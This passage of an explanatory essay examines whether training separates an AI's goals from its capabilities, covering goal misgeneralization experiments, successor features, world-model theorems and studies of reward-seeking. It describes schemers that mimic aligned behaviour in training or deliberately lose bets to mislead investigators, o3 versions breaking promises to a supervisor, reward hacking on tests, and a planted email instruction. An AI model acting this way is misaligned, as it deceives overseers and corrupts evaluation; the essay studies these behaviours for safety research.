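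On this point Armstrong and Mindermann also disagree with Belrose and Pope, who hold that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. They argue that the change would otherwise have no practical consequences. The cake-lover and the anti-rational cake-hater are counterexamples, because they behave identically in every situation but a helper should treat them differently. Belrose and Pope's argument is more convincing if the aim is to predict what an AI will do. Someone who knew which door the robot would choose in every situation could predict its deliveries without knowing what it wanted.

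### Whether to keep the analogy

The best reason to keep the analogy is that fitting the data doesn't determine a single decomposition, whether into position and brightness or into goals and capabilities. This holds even when the factors aren't independent. Locatello and colleagues mention a more general argument, familiar from research on causality, that infinitely many models can generate the same distribution of observations.

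Because a learner's bias has to suit its data, the analogy also leads developers to ask whether the robot's network tends to learn colours or directions, and whether they can arrange the doors so that this tendency helps. A few training deliveries to a red door on the south side would separate the two targets, much as pairs of pictures separate position from brightness. A schemer would also deliver those parcels correctly, so these deliveries would not expose it.

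The case for dropping the analogy is that none of this requires the theorem. The robot example uses only simple counting to show that training data can leave a target undetermined. The theorem adds a way to mix independent factors without changing their distribution, which has no clear counterpart in an agent with one constant reward. Citing the theorem can also make an empirical claim about gradient descent look like a mathematical certainty.

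This objection rules out using the theorem to predict what training will produce, because the probability of a schemer or of a goal component depends on biases that the theorem doesn't specify. The objection is weaker against using the analogy to ask what those biases are, but that question has to cover the agent's structure as well as the content of its goal. Someone might use the analogy to argue that training can't choose between the red door and the north door, while assuming that the robot has a single target. This argument applies the analogy to the one-in-two step but not to the one-in-512 step before it.

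## Agents trained on many goals: separation by design

The delivery robot had the same target throughout training, so it never needed an instruction. Suppose its developers now label every parcel with one of ten doors, each equally often. A robot that ignores the labels will deliver one parcel in ten correctly, on average. To do better, it must use the label to choose a door, but it can use the same steering and obstacle avoidance for every parcel.

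Such a robot is a *goal-conditioned agent*. Its policy, $\pi(a \mid h, g)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ given the history $h$ so far and a goal $g$. The agent can receive a different goal without further training.

In the impossibility theorem, the learner never sees the factors behind its data. An agent trained on many goals is shown its goal as it varies, so its designers have already separated goals from everything else and the agent doesn't have to discover that split. But the agent can still learn the wrong meaning for a goal's label. If a robot is trained to go to the red door, and the red door is the north door in every training building, it may learn that "red" means north.

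### Successor features

A goal-conditioned agent could still learn a separate routine for each goal. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to share knowledge between goals. They write the reward at each step as a weighted sum of features:

$$r = \boldsymbol{\phi} \cdot \mathbf{w} = \phi_1 w_1 + \phi_2 w_2 + \dots$$

The features $\boldsymbol{\phi}$ describe what happens at that step, such as how much water and food an animal gets. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ specify how much each feature is currently worth, so they represent the goal. An animal puts a high weight on water when it is thirsty and on food when it is hungry.

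The value of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. Because the weights are the same at every step, we can take them outside the sum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[\boldsymbol{\phi}_{t+1} + \gamma \boldsymbol{\phi}_{t+2} + \gamma^2 \boldsymbol{\phi}_{t+3} + \dots\big] \cdot \mathbf{w} = \boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s, a) \cdot \mathbf{w}.$$

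The *successor features* $\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s, a)$ predict how much of each feature the agent will get if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. For a given policy, these predictions don't depend on the weights, so when the goal changes, the agent can multiply its old predictions by the new weights.

For example, imagine an animal at a fork in a path, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The left path leads to a pond with 10 units of water and then to a bush with 2 units of food. The right path leads to an orchard with 8 units of food and then to a second fork, where the animal can go to a puddle with 3 units of water or a nut tree with 5 units of food. The animal learned its predictions while it was thirsty, so they assume that it will choose the puddle. Its successor features, with water first and food second, are

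$$\boldsymbol{\psi}(\text{left}) = (10,\; 0.9 \times 2) = (10,\; 1.8), \qquad \boldsymbol{\psi}(\text{right}) = (0.9 \times 3,\; 8) = (2.7,\; 8).$$

| The animal is | Weights (water, food) | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 1, 0 | 10 | 2.7 | Left |
| Hungry | 0, 1 | 1.8 | 8 | Right |
| Equally thirsty and hungry | 1, 1 | 11.8 | 10.7 | Left |

When the animal becomes hungry instead of thirsty, its best action changes from left to right, and it can switch without further learning.

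The last choice in the table is a mistake. An animal that values water and food equally should go right and then visit the nut tree, a route worth $8 + 0.9 \times 5 = 12.5$. The animal goes left because its predictions still assume that it would choose the puddle. The separation is therefore incomplete, because the predictions depend on a policy that the animal learned for an earlier goal.

Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies and choosing the action with the highest value under any of them. If the animal had also stored predictions from a time when it was hungry, it would find the plan worth 12.5. With exact predictions, they prove that this method does at least as well on a new goal as any of the stored policies. If the agent has stored the best policies for goals $\mathbf{w}_1, \mathbf{w}_2, \dots$, its shortfall from the best possible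 value on a new goal $\mathbf{w}$ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1 - \gamma}\, \phi_{\max} \min_j \|\mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}_j\|,$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, and the nearest practised goal is 0.1 away. The shortfall is then at most 2, while no policy could earn more than 10. The guarantee becomes weaker as the new goal moves further from those the agent has practised.

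In one test of the method, an agent collected objects in four rooms. It faced 250 tasks of 20,000 steps each, which differed in the rewards for three kinds of object. On average, it earned more than twice as much reward as an agent that reused whole policies. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained to reach four targets also got better at reaching eight others. But the designers had given the arm 12 features, one for its distance from each target, so it didn't have to discover what its goals might depend on.

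With only one goal, the formula can hold without separating anything, because the reward itself can serve as the only feature, with a weight of 1. The successor feature is then the ordinary value of an action. The split becomes useful when the same features have to serve several rewards. Even then, the individual weights aren't identifiable if the agent learns its own features. An agent that predicted the sum and difference of water and food could make the same choices with different weights.

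Newer behavioural foundation models learn without a reward function. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they train a family of policies, one for each goal vector, so that their predictions no longer depend on a policy for another goal. When someone later provides a reward function, linear regression finds the goal vector that fits it, and the agent can start acting at once. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) calls this zero-shot reinforcement learning, which allows no further planning or learning after the reward function is given.

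### What success on many goals requires

These systems have a separate goal input because engineers built one. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if a goal-conditioned agent does well on many goals, its policy must contain an approximate *world model*, whatever the agent's internal design. This model estimates the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

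The agents act in a fully observable environment with a finite number of states. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ for goals up to depth $n$ if its chance of achieving each one is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

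For any $n$ greater than 1, someone who knows only the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1 - P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}.$$

Suppose the true probability is 0.5 and the goal depth is 51. If the agent succeeds as often as possible, the error is at most $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. If it succeeds only half as often as possible, the error is at most 0.14. At a depth of 5,001, the error is at most 0.01 for an agent that succeeds as often as possible.

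In the proof, an investigator learns what the agent knows by offering it bets. Suppose a robot can sometimes open a sticky door by pushing it, and the investigator wants to know how often. The investigator gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then push the door 25 times, with at most $k$ pushes succeeding, or raise its right arm and then push 25 times, with more than $k$ succeeding. The robot has to choose an arm before the first push, so a capable robot raises the one that goes with the more likely result.

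The investigator repeats the question for each $k$ from 0 to 25 and notes where the robot switches arms. If the door opens half the time, a perfect robot first raises its left arm when $k$ is 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. The investigator never has to watch it push the door. (Each push counts as two sub-goals, one for making it and one for its result. Raising an arm adds another, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth 51.)

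Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals are all immediate. If a robot only has to choose between pushing and pulling to open a door at the next step, it needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. It would act the same whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals puts no useful limit on any transition probability. The result therefore requires goals that take several steps, as well as variety.

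The theorem is about the information in a policy. Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the agent uses a world model to plan. A table that listed the right action for every history and goal would meet their definition of a capable agent. An investigator could calculate the probabilities from this table, even though it would have no separate parts for knowledge, planning and goals.

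The theorem supports the idea that capabilities learned for some goals can serve others. The proof uses only a small set of simple bets, but an accurate world model is enough, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. An agent that has learned a limited range of tasks may therefore contain the information needed to pursue goals it was not trained on, though it may not be able to use that information.

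### Agents that cannot see everything

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't fully observe their environment. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half and has a looser error bound. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 51 and no avoidable failures, the bound is about 0.18 instead of 0.1.

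Even a robot in complete darkness has to know how its environment works, because its goals still refer to the true state of the world. After choosing which arm to raise, the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door 25 times. To succeed as often as possible, it has to make the right choice at the start, which requires knowing which outcome was more likely. Cifuentes notes that the result can fail if goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looks the same, an optimal agent may not need to know any of the probabilities.

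*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a result for agents whose goals are to predict their own future observations, and it requires a low failure rate only on average. To do well, an agent must remember enough to distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions. This memory doesn't generally determine the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states that its goals never test.

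An agent may also have to work out which environment it is in. Two buildings might have identical corridors, but only one has a working lift. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that if the same goal requires different actions at the same place in two such environments, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them. In their model, the memory depends only on the history, and the agent combines this memory with the goal when choosing an action. They build in this separation, along with the goal input, so the theorem doesn't explain why a network would develop it.

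### World model, goal and policy

Richens and colleagues present their result as the third side of a triangle in which one can try to infer any corner from the other two.

| What is known | What one can work out | Method |
|---|---|---|
| World model and goal | Policy | Planning |
| Policy and world model | Goal | Inverse reinforcement learning |
| Policy and goals | World model | The bets described above |

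Of the last two methods, one needs the agent's best policy in several environments to determine a goal fully, and the other needs its policy for several goals to determine a world model.

The driver who went to the café next to the old station illustrates the third method. If we know that the driver wanted to reach the station, the journey is evidence that their map is out of date. Richens and colleagues describe a similar version of their theorem, for an agent that acts almost optimally according to its own beliefs. We can then infer the agent's beliefs from its bets, whether or not those beliefs are true.

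Each side of the triangle assumes that the agent is reasonably competent. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity arises because the observer knows neither the goal nor the planner. When developers choose the goal, they can count how often the agent achieves it, so they would notice if an anti-rational robot kept a door shut after being told to open it. But this check works only if the agent is trying to achieve the goal they gave it. A schemer could lose some of the bets on purpose, which would lead the investigator to calculate the wrong probabilities.

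### Networks that evolved under changing goals

Engineers gave all these agents a goal input. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon tested whether changing goals could lead networks to develop separate parts without one. They simulated the evolution of small networks under either a fixed goal or varying goals that changed the overall problem but kept the same sub-problems. The networks became modular under the varying goals but not under the fixed one.

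*Facilitated Variation* (2008) describes a similar experiment with circuits made of logic gates. A simulated genome specified the wiring of each circuit. The genomes mutated at random, and selection favoured the circuits that gave the right output for the most combinations of inputs. When the goal was fixed, the circuits evolved a tangled design, even though the goal could be broken down into three simple operations.

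Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeatedly changing the goal pushes a population towards networks that are close to good solutions for all the goals. A task used in this line of research shows why such networks might be modular. A network takes eight pixels as input and determines whether there is an object on both the left and the right. Later, the goal changes to determining whether there is an object on either side. A network with a separate detector for each side can keep both detectors and change only the part that combines their results, while a tangled network may need changes throughout.

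The combining part resembles a goal component, because changing it redirects the network while its detectors stay the same. But the network doesn't receive its current goal as an input, so mutations must rewire it whenever the goal changes. This rewiring is closer to Carlsmith's concern that a small change to a model's parameters could turn its existing skills towards a new goal.

Modularity can also evolve when the goal is fixed. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks on the eight-pixel task with a single goal, but in some runs they also selected for fewer or shorter connections. After 25,000 generations, the networks from these runs scored 0.42 on a measure of modularity, compared with 0.18 for networks selected only for performance. They handled the left and right sides in separate modules in 56 per cent of runs, while the others never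 did. When the goal then changed from "both sides" to "either side", the networks selected for fewer or shorter connections typically adapted in three generations, compared with 65 for the others. Separation saved resources here, whereas Belrose and Pope argued that a goal slot would waste them.

*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) reports that varying the goals has this effect only when they change at certain rates, and that some types of network don't show it.

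### How far language models resemble these agents

A language model gets a new task in almost every prompt and uses the same weights for every task. If it ignored the task, it would do as badly in training as the robot that ignored its labels. Richens and colleagues include following instructions among the goals their theorem covers. Language models also carry out tasks with many steps, so the exception for immediate goals doesn't apply to them.

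The theorem still doesn't transfer directly to language models. It assumes a finite, unchanging environment and a limit on failures across a whole family of goals, and neither assumption holds for a language model in ordinary use. A prompt also has no separate place for the goal. The same text may contain an instruction, background facts and a document by someone who wants something else. If a user asks for a summary of an email that ends "forward this to all your colleagues", the model has to work out that only the user's request is its task. The goal is again a factor that the model must infer from data, although training can help by combining the same instruction with many different documents.

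Even when a model identifies its task correctly, the task is not a goal that it holds from one prompt to the next. A taxi driver who takes one passenger to the station and another to the airport might be working for the fares, enjoying the driving, or learning the city's streets to prepare for a robbery. Adding more destinations wouldn't reveal the motive, because a driver with any of these motives would take every passenger to the right place.

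A model that does whatever task it receives can behave just like a schemer throughout training. The task varies from prompt to prompt, but training always rewards the model for doing it. Developers can vary what they reward, for example by rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests, but a schemer would also learn when to refuse.

Successor-feature agents don't have this problem in the same form, because their designers wrote the rule that connects the goal to the action. The program multiplies the predictions by the weights and picks the action with the highest value. No one writes such a rule for a language model, so training has to produce whatever makes it act on its prompt. That could be a simple tendency to follow instructions or a calculation that following them will bring some benefit later.

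Training on many tasks gives a reason to expect a model to represent its current task separately from its general abilities. It also makes it more plausible that those abilities could serve a goal no developer intended. But a model with only a habit of doing the task in front of it would perform just as well, so the variety of tasks doesn't explain why a model would have the kind of lasting goal that scheming requires.

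## Agents trained on one goal: what experiments show

In the delivery robot's training, the red door was always the north door, and no label indicated whether colour or position mattered. Researchers have recreated this problem on a small scale by training agents where two goals always coincide, then testing them where the goals conflict. The tests show whether an agent stays capable and which goal, if any, its behaviour fits.

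### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" therefore required the same actions throughout training, a case of goal-environment ambiguity. The levels varied in other ways, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

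The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

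A few training situations that distinguished between possible goals changed what agents pursued. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents became much more likely to go for the coin, and a larger share helped further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level. Agents trained on these levels also found coins in the other 80 per cent, where they had never seen one. A little of the right variation helped in a way that more of the same data could not, as it did with pairs of pictures that share only some factors.

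The CoinRun results support the view that an agent can keep its capabilities in new situations without having the intended goal. But they also suggest that training favours some goals over others. Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from several random seeds. If training favoured no goal, some runs should have produced an agent that sought the coin. They expect agents to learn whichever stand-in for the intended goal is easiest to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features or provides more frequent feedback.

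### "Move right" as a goal or a habit

The agents in CoinRun had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward each situation would lead to. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to assign high value to touching the end wall.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the actor was also heading for it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right, away from the place the critic valued most. Anyone who treated the critic as the agent's goal component would have predicted the wrong behaviour. This supports the view that a single, separate goal component needs its own explanation.

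An agent that keeps going past the end of the level may have no destination, only a habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles. This explanation works less well for agents that Langosco and colleagues trained in mazes. One was trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it still found its way to that corner, which it could not have done by always moving in one direction. Another was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding mazes where the line blocked the way.

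A third agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth picking up every key. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it also tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying. The agent might want keys for their own sake, but a habit of heading for anything that looks like a key would explain the behaviour equally well.

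Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test for telling a goal from a mere routine. It compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first averages over possible reward functions $R$ and measures how probable the path is if the agent is pursuing one of them. The second averages over fixed policies $d$ that pursue no goal. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. An agent counts as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in a new situation but its path is more probable under the first than under the second.

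They tried the test in a small grid where the only possible goals were to reach particular squares. For a policy that reliably went to the square where the goal used to be, the first explanation made the path about 8 million times more probable than the second did. For a policy that had memorised a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, the second explanation was about 14 times more probable than the first.

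The test makes "acting as if it had a goal" precise, but it assumes that an agent with a goal tends to head for it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it assumes a sensible planner, and behaviour alone can't establish that the agent is one. Langosco and colleagues mention that a CoinRun agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. Such an agent could have coins as its goal but be bad at recognising them. Training with moved coins might then have improved the agent's ability to recognise coins without changing its goal.

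### How rare distinguishing situations can be

Developers can't always tell which situations distinguish the intended goal from others, so such situations may be rare in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how rare these situations can be before ordinary training fails to correct the wrong goal.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses reward in at most 1 per cent of mazes, so its average reward is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training usually stops a little short of the optimum. If a shortfall of 0.02 is allowed, training may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal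 perfectly when the share of levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one is no larger than the allowed shortfall.

They compare this with training based on *regret*, the difference between what a policy $\pi$ earns in a level $\theta$ and the most that any policy could earn there:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta).$$

An adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there but up to 1 when it isn't, so the adversary would keep choosing levels where the cheese is elsewhere. If training gets within 0.02 of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's reward will also be within 0.02 of the best possible on any mixture of the levels.

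The team tested this in three kinds of maze. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001 and 10 per cent of the basic training mixture, from which ordinary training drew levels at random.

| Maze | Intended goal | Wrong goal that usually coincided with it | Distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
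| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

With fewer distinguishing levels, ordinary training produced agents that failed when the goals conflicted. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that these agents were still competent. The agents earned high rewards in familiar kinds of levels, and in the distinguishing levels they scored highly on the wrong goal.

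In the mazes with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing levels. The best method used an adversary that could edit levels and was given the value of the highest possible reward in each. This method succeeded in all three kinds of maze at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one level in 100,000. But when the adversary had to estimate the highest possible reward from the agent's own attempts, the method did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training did. High scores were rare in levels with few chests, which made it hard to estimate how much better the agent could have done.

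These results are strong evidence that capable behaviour can serve the wrong goal, but they also show that the outcome depends heavily on which training levels developers choose. In another test, which bears on whether the agents had a goal component, the team kept the walls of one maze fixed and moved the cheese. When training included more distinguishing levels or used a better method, the mouse found the cheese in a larger share of positions. A mouse with a component set to either "cheese" or "corner" should have switched all at once. The gradual change fits a collection of habits better, although a mouse that wanted both the cheese and the corner might also go for whichever was easier to reach.

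Regret-based training works only if developers can create levels that distinguish the intended goal from other goals, and reward the intended goal in them. It would not correct a competent schemer, because the schemer would earn full reward, and so have no regret, in any level it believed was part of training.

### Changing what a language model believes about its grader

In CoinRun, the researchers could separate the two goals by moving a coin. It is harder to separate "do what the developers intend" from "do what the grader rewards", where the grader is the automated process that scores a language model's answers. Adding tasks doesn't help if every grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed the model's beliefs to create a situation where the two goals would lead to different behaviour.

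They trained a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. If the first copy mainly uses double quotation marks in a share $r_1$ of its programs, and the second copy in a share $r_2$, the measure is the difference in log-odds:

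$$\ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}.$$

A positive value means the model's output favors the grader. The documents described only what each party preferred, never AI systems acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't simply copy behavior from them.

An earlier design, which taught the model about only one party, failed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional EU law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it adopted the style. Stating the preferences in the prompt has a different drawback, because a model may recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 did so in one transcript and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

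Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. They also applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more on average, though the trend varied in strength between tests. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

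In another test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
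|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise in most cases, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred the opposite.

This is evidence that training on capabilities can also change whose wishes a model follows, which doesn't fit the idea that training is indifferent to everything except capabilities. But the two goals, satisfying the grader and satisfying the users, may sometimes have conflicted during training. Coding models can sometimes pass tests by cheating, and wherever o3 did so, training would have directly rewarded it for satisfying the grader over the users.

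A collection of very narrow habits is a poor explanation, because the model is unlikely to have learned a separate habit during its original training for each coding style that a fictional grader might prefer. It must have had some way to use a new fact about the grader to choose its behaviour, much as a goal-conditioned agent uses a new label to choose a route. This could still be a single habit that applies only to coding, such as using any information about how the code will be graded. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, not as a trait it must have on every task.

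The early version might also have been just as inclined to follow the grader but worse at applying what it learned from the documents. Preferences between the other parties changed only slightly, which is some evidence against this, because better use of the documents could have affected those preferences too. The sets of documents may also differ in unnoticed ways that favour one party.

### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

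*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* uses the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology to describe how unrewarded traits spread. In the simplest case, an update multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight $w$ that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities. If $z$ is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, the share of answers with the trait changes by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

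Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and 60 per cent of those answers are correct, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. If correct answers have a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0, the covariance is 0.016 and the average weight is 0.52. Dividing the first by the second shows that the share of answers involving such reasoning rises by about 3 percentage points, to 23 per cent. In experiments with language models, the equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

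How far a trait spreads may depend on how varied the training is. If a model makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task, it may learn a trick that works only there. If those attempts are split evenly across 100 kinds of task, the model can practise each specialised trick in only 100 of them, but it can still practise a strategy that works everywhere in all 10,000. Working out what the grader rewards is one such strategy. Apollo Research and its co-authors therefore predict that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

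*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simulation. The less often a model initially reasons about reward, the more varied its training has to be before such reasoning takes over. This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives the model an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as specialised skills do. One reader replied that specialised drives might make the best strategies easier to notice and learn. Another pointed out that arithmetic also works across many tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training could also favour a general tendency to do what the user asked, as long as that tendency earns as much reward.

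This prediction is consistent with CoinRun, where more variety led agents to the intended goal because moving the coin separated it from the end of the level. If a training set gains a thousand new tasks and the grader rewards the intended behaviour in all of them, it still contains no case where what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

The evidence from o3 may not apply to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training might not have favoured reward-seeking, but the effect could also be absent if the model didn't apply its new beliefs. Højmark and colleagues found that their own models often failed to recall such beliefs on some tasks.

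### Changing a disposition and keeping the skills

If a goal can vary while capabilities stay the same, it should be possible to change a trained model's disposition without damaging its skills. Højmark and colleagues found that fairly narrow training can have a broad effect on a disposition. They took a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, and measured how much its behaviour depended on beliefs about the grader. Its average shift towards the grader's preferences was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The comparison excludes responses without a valid solution, so it doesn't show whether the training also made the model a worse programmer.

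*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a small experiment that closely resembles the problem of the red door and the north door. Researchers trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The data alone didn't indicate which trait mattered. During training, one copy of the model received the instruction "You always respond in Spanish," and another received "You always speak in all-caps." The researchers then tested both with the neutral instruction "Be concise."

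In most of its answers, each copy showed only the trait that its instruction had not mentioned. The copy told to speak Spanish answered in all-capitals English, and the other answered in Spanish without capitals. A third copy, told only to be helpful, learned both traits. A plausible explanation is that a model already following an instruction to speak Spanish can fit the data by learning the capitals, without changing its usual language.

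The training answers were the same in all three cases, so a single sentence of context determined which trait the model kept. This supports the claim that training data can fail to determine which trait a model learns, and shows that a small amount of extra information can be enough to determine it. To separate the traits, someone had to know in advance which two coincided and be able to name them. It may be much harder to write such an instruction for scheming, which developers may not know is present.

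*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that how aligned a model becomes depends partly on how the texts in its first stage of training discuss AI systems. Later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. Two models can therefore go through the same final training and still differ in their dispositions, which fits the view that training leaves the goal open. But the difference here came from the texts, which developers can choose, rather than from chance.

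In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) set aside some of a network's parameters to hold any cheating it learned. When a monitor detected an attempt to cheat during reinforcement learning, the resulting changes went only to those parameters, which the researchers deleted after training. This could remove cheating, including kinds the monitor had not been able to detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used small models and simple monitors.

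That result shows that skills and an unwanted disposition can sometimes end up in different parts of a network. It doesn't show that ordinary training would separate them, because the researchers chose the parameters and used the monitor's verdicts as labels. The deleted part might also have contained techniques for cheating rather than the disposition to cheat, in which case deleting it would prevent cheating without removing the disposition.

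Researchers can also change a disposition by altering a network's internal activity while it runs. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, describes a method that uses *persona vectors*. Researchers compare a model's internal activity on examples with and without a trait, such as flattery or malice. The difference gives a direction in the space of possible activity, and shifting the activity along this direction strengthens or weakens the trait. Qureshi adds that this gives control over the behaviour but doesn't fully explain the model's concept of something as complex as "evil".

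Altering a model's internal activity to change its disposition may also affect its performance. Højmark and colleagues report work by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to cheat in. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour but also reduced the reward it earned in training. The representation may also have supported useful skills, which would mean that the disposition and the capabilities were entangled. Alternatively, some of the reward may have come from cheating, in which case the lower score doesn't mean that the model had become less able. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring performance on tasks where cheating earns nothing.

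### Whether a disposition is a goal

A tendency to write in capitals is a disposition, but few people would call it a goal. A model with a goal should look for another way to achieve it when the usual way fails, whereas a model that merely tends to write in capitals has no reason to do anything else to bring about more capital letters. By this standard, the experiment with Spanish and capitals shows that training can separate two traits, but not that it can separate a goal from capabilities.

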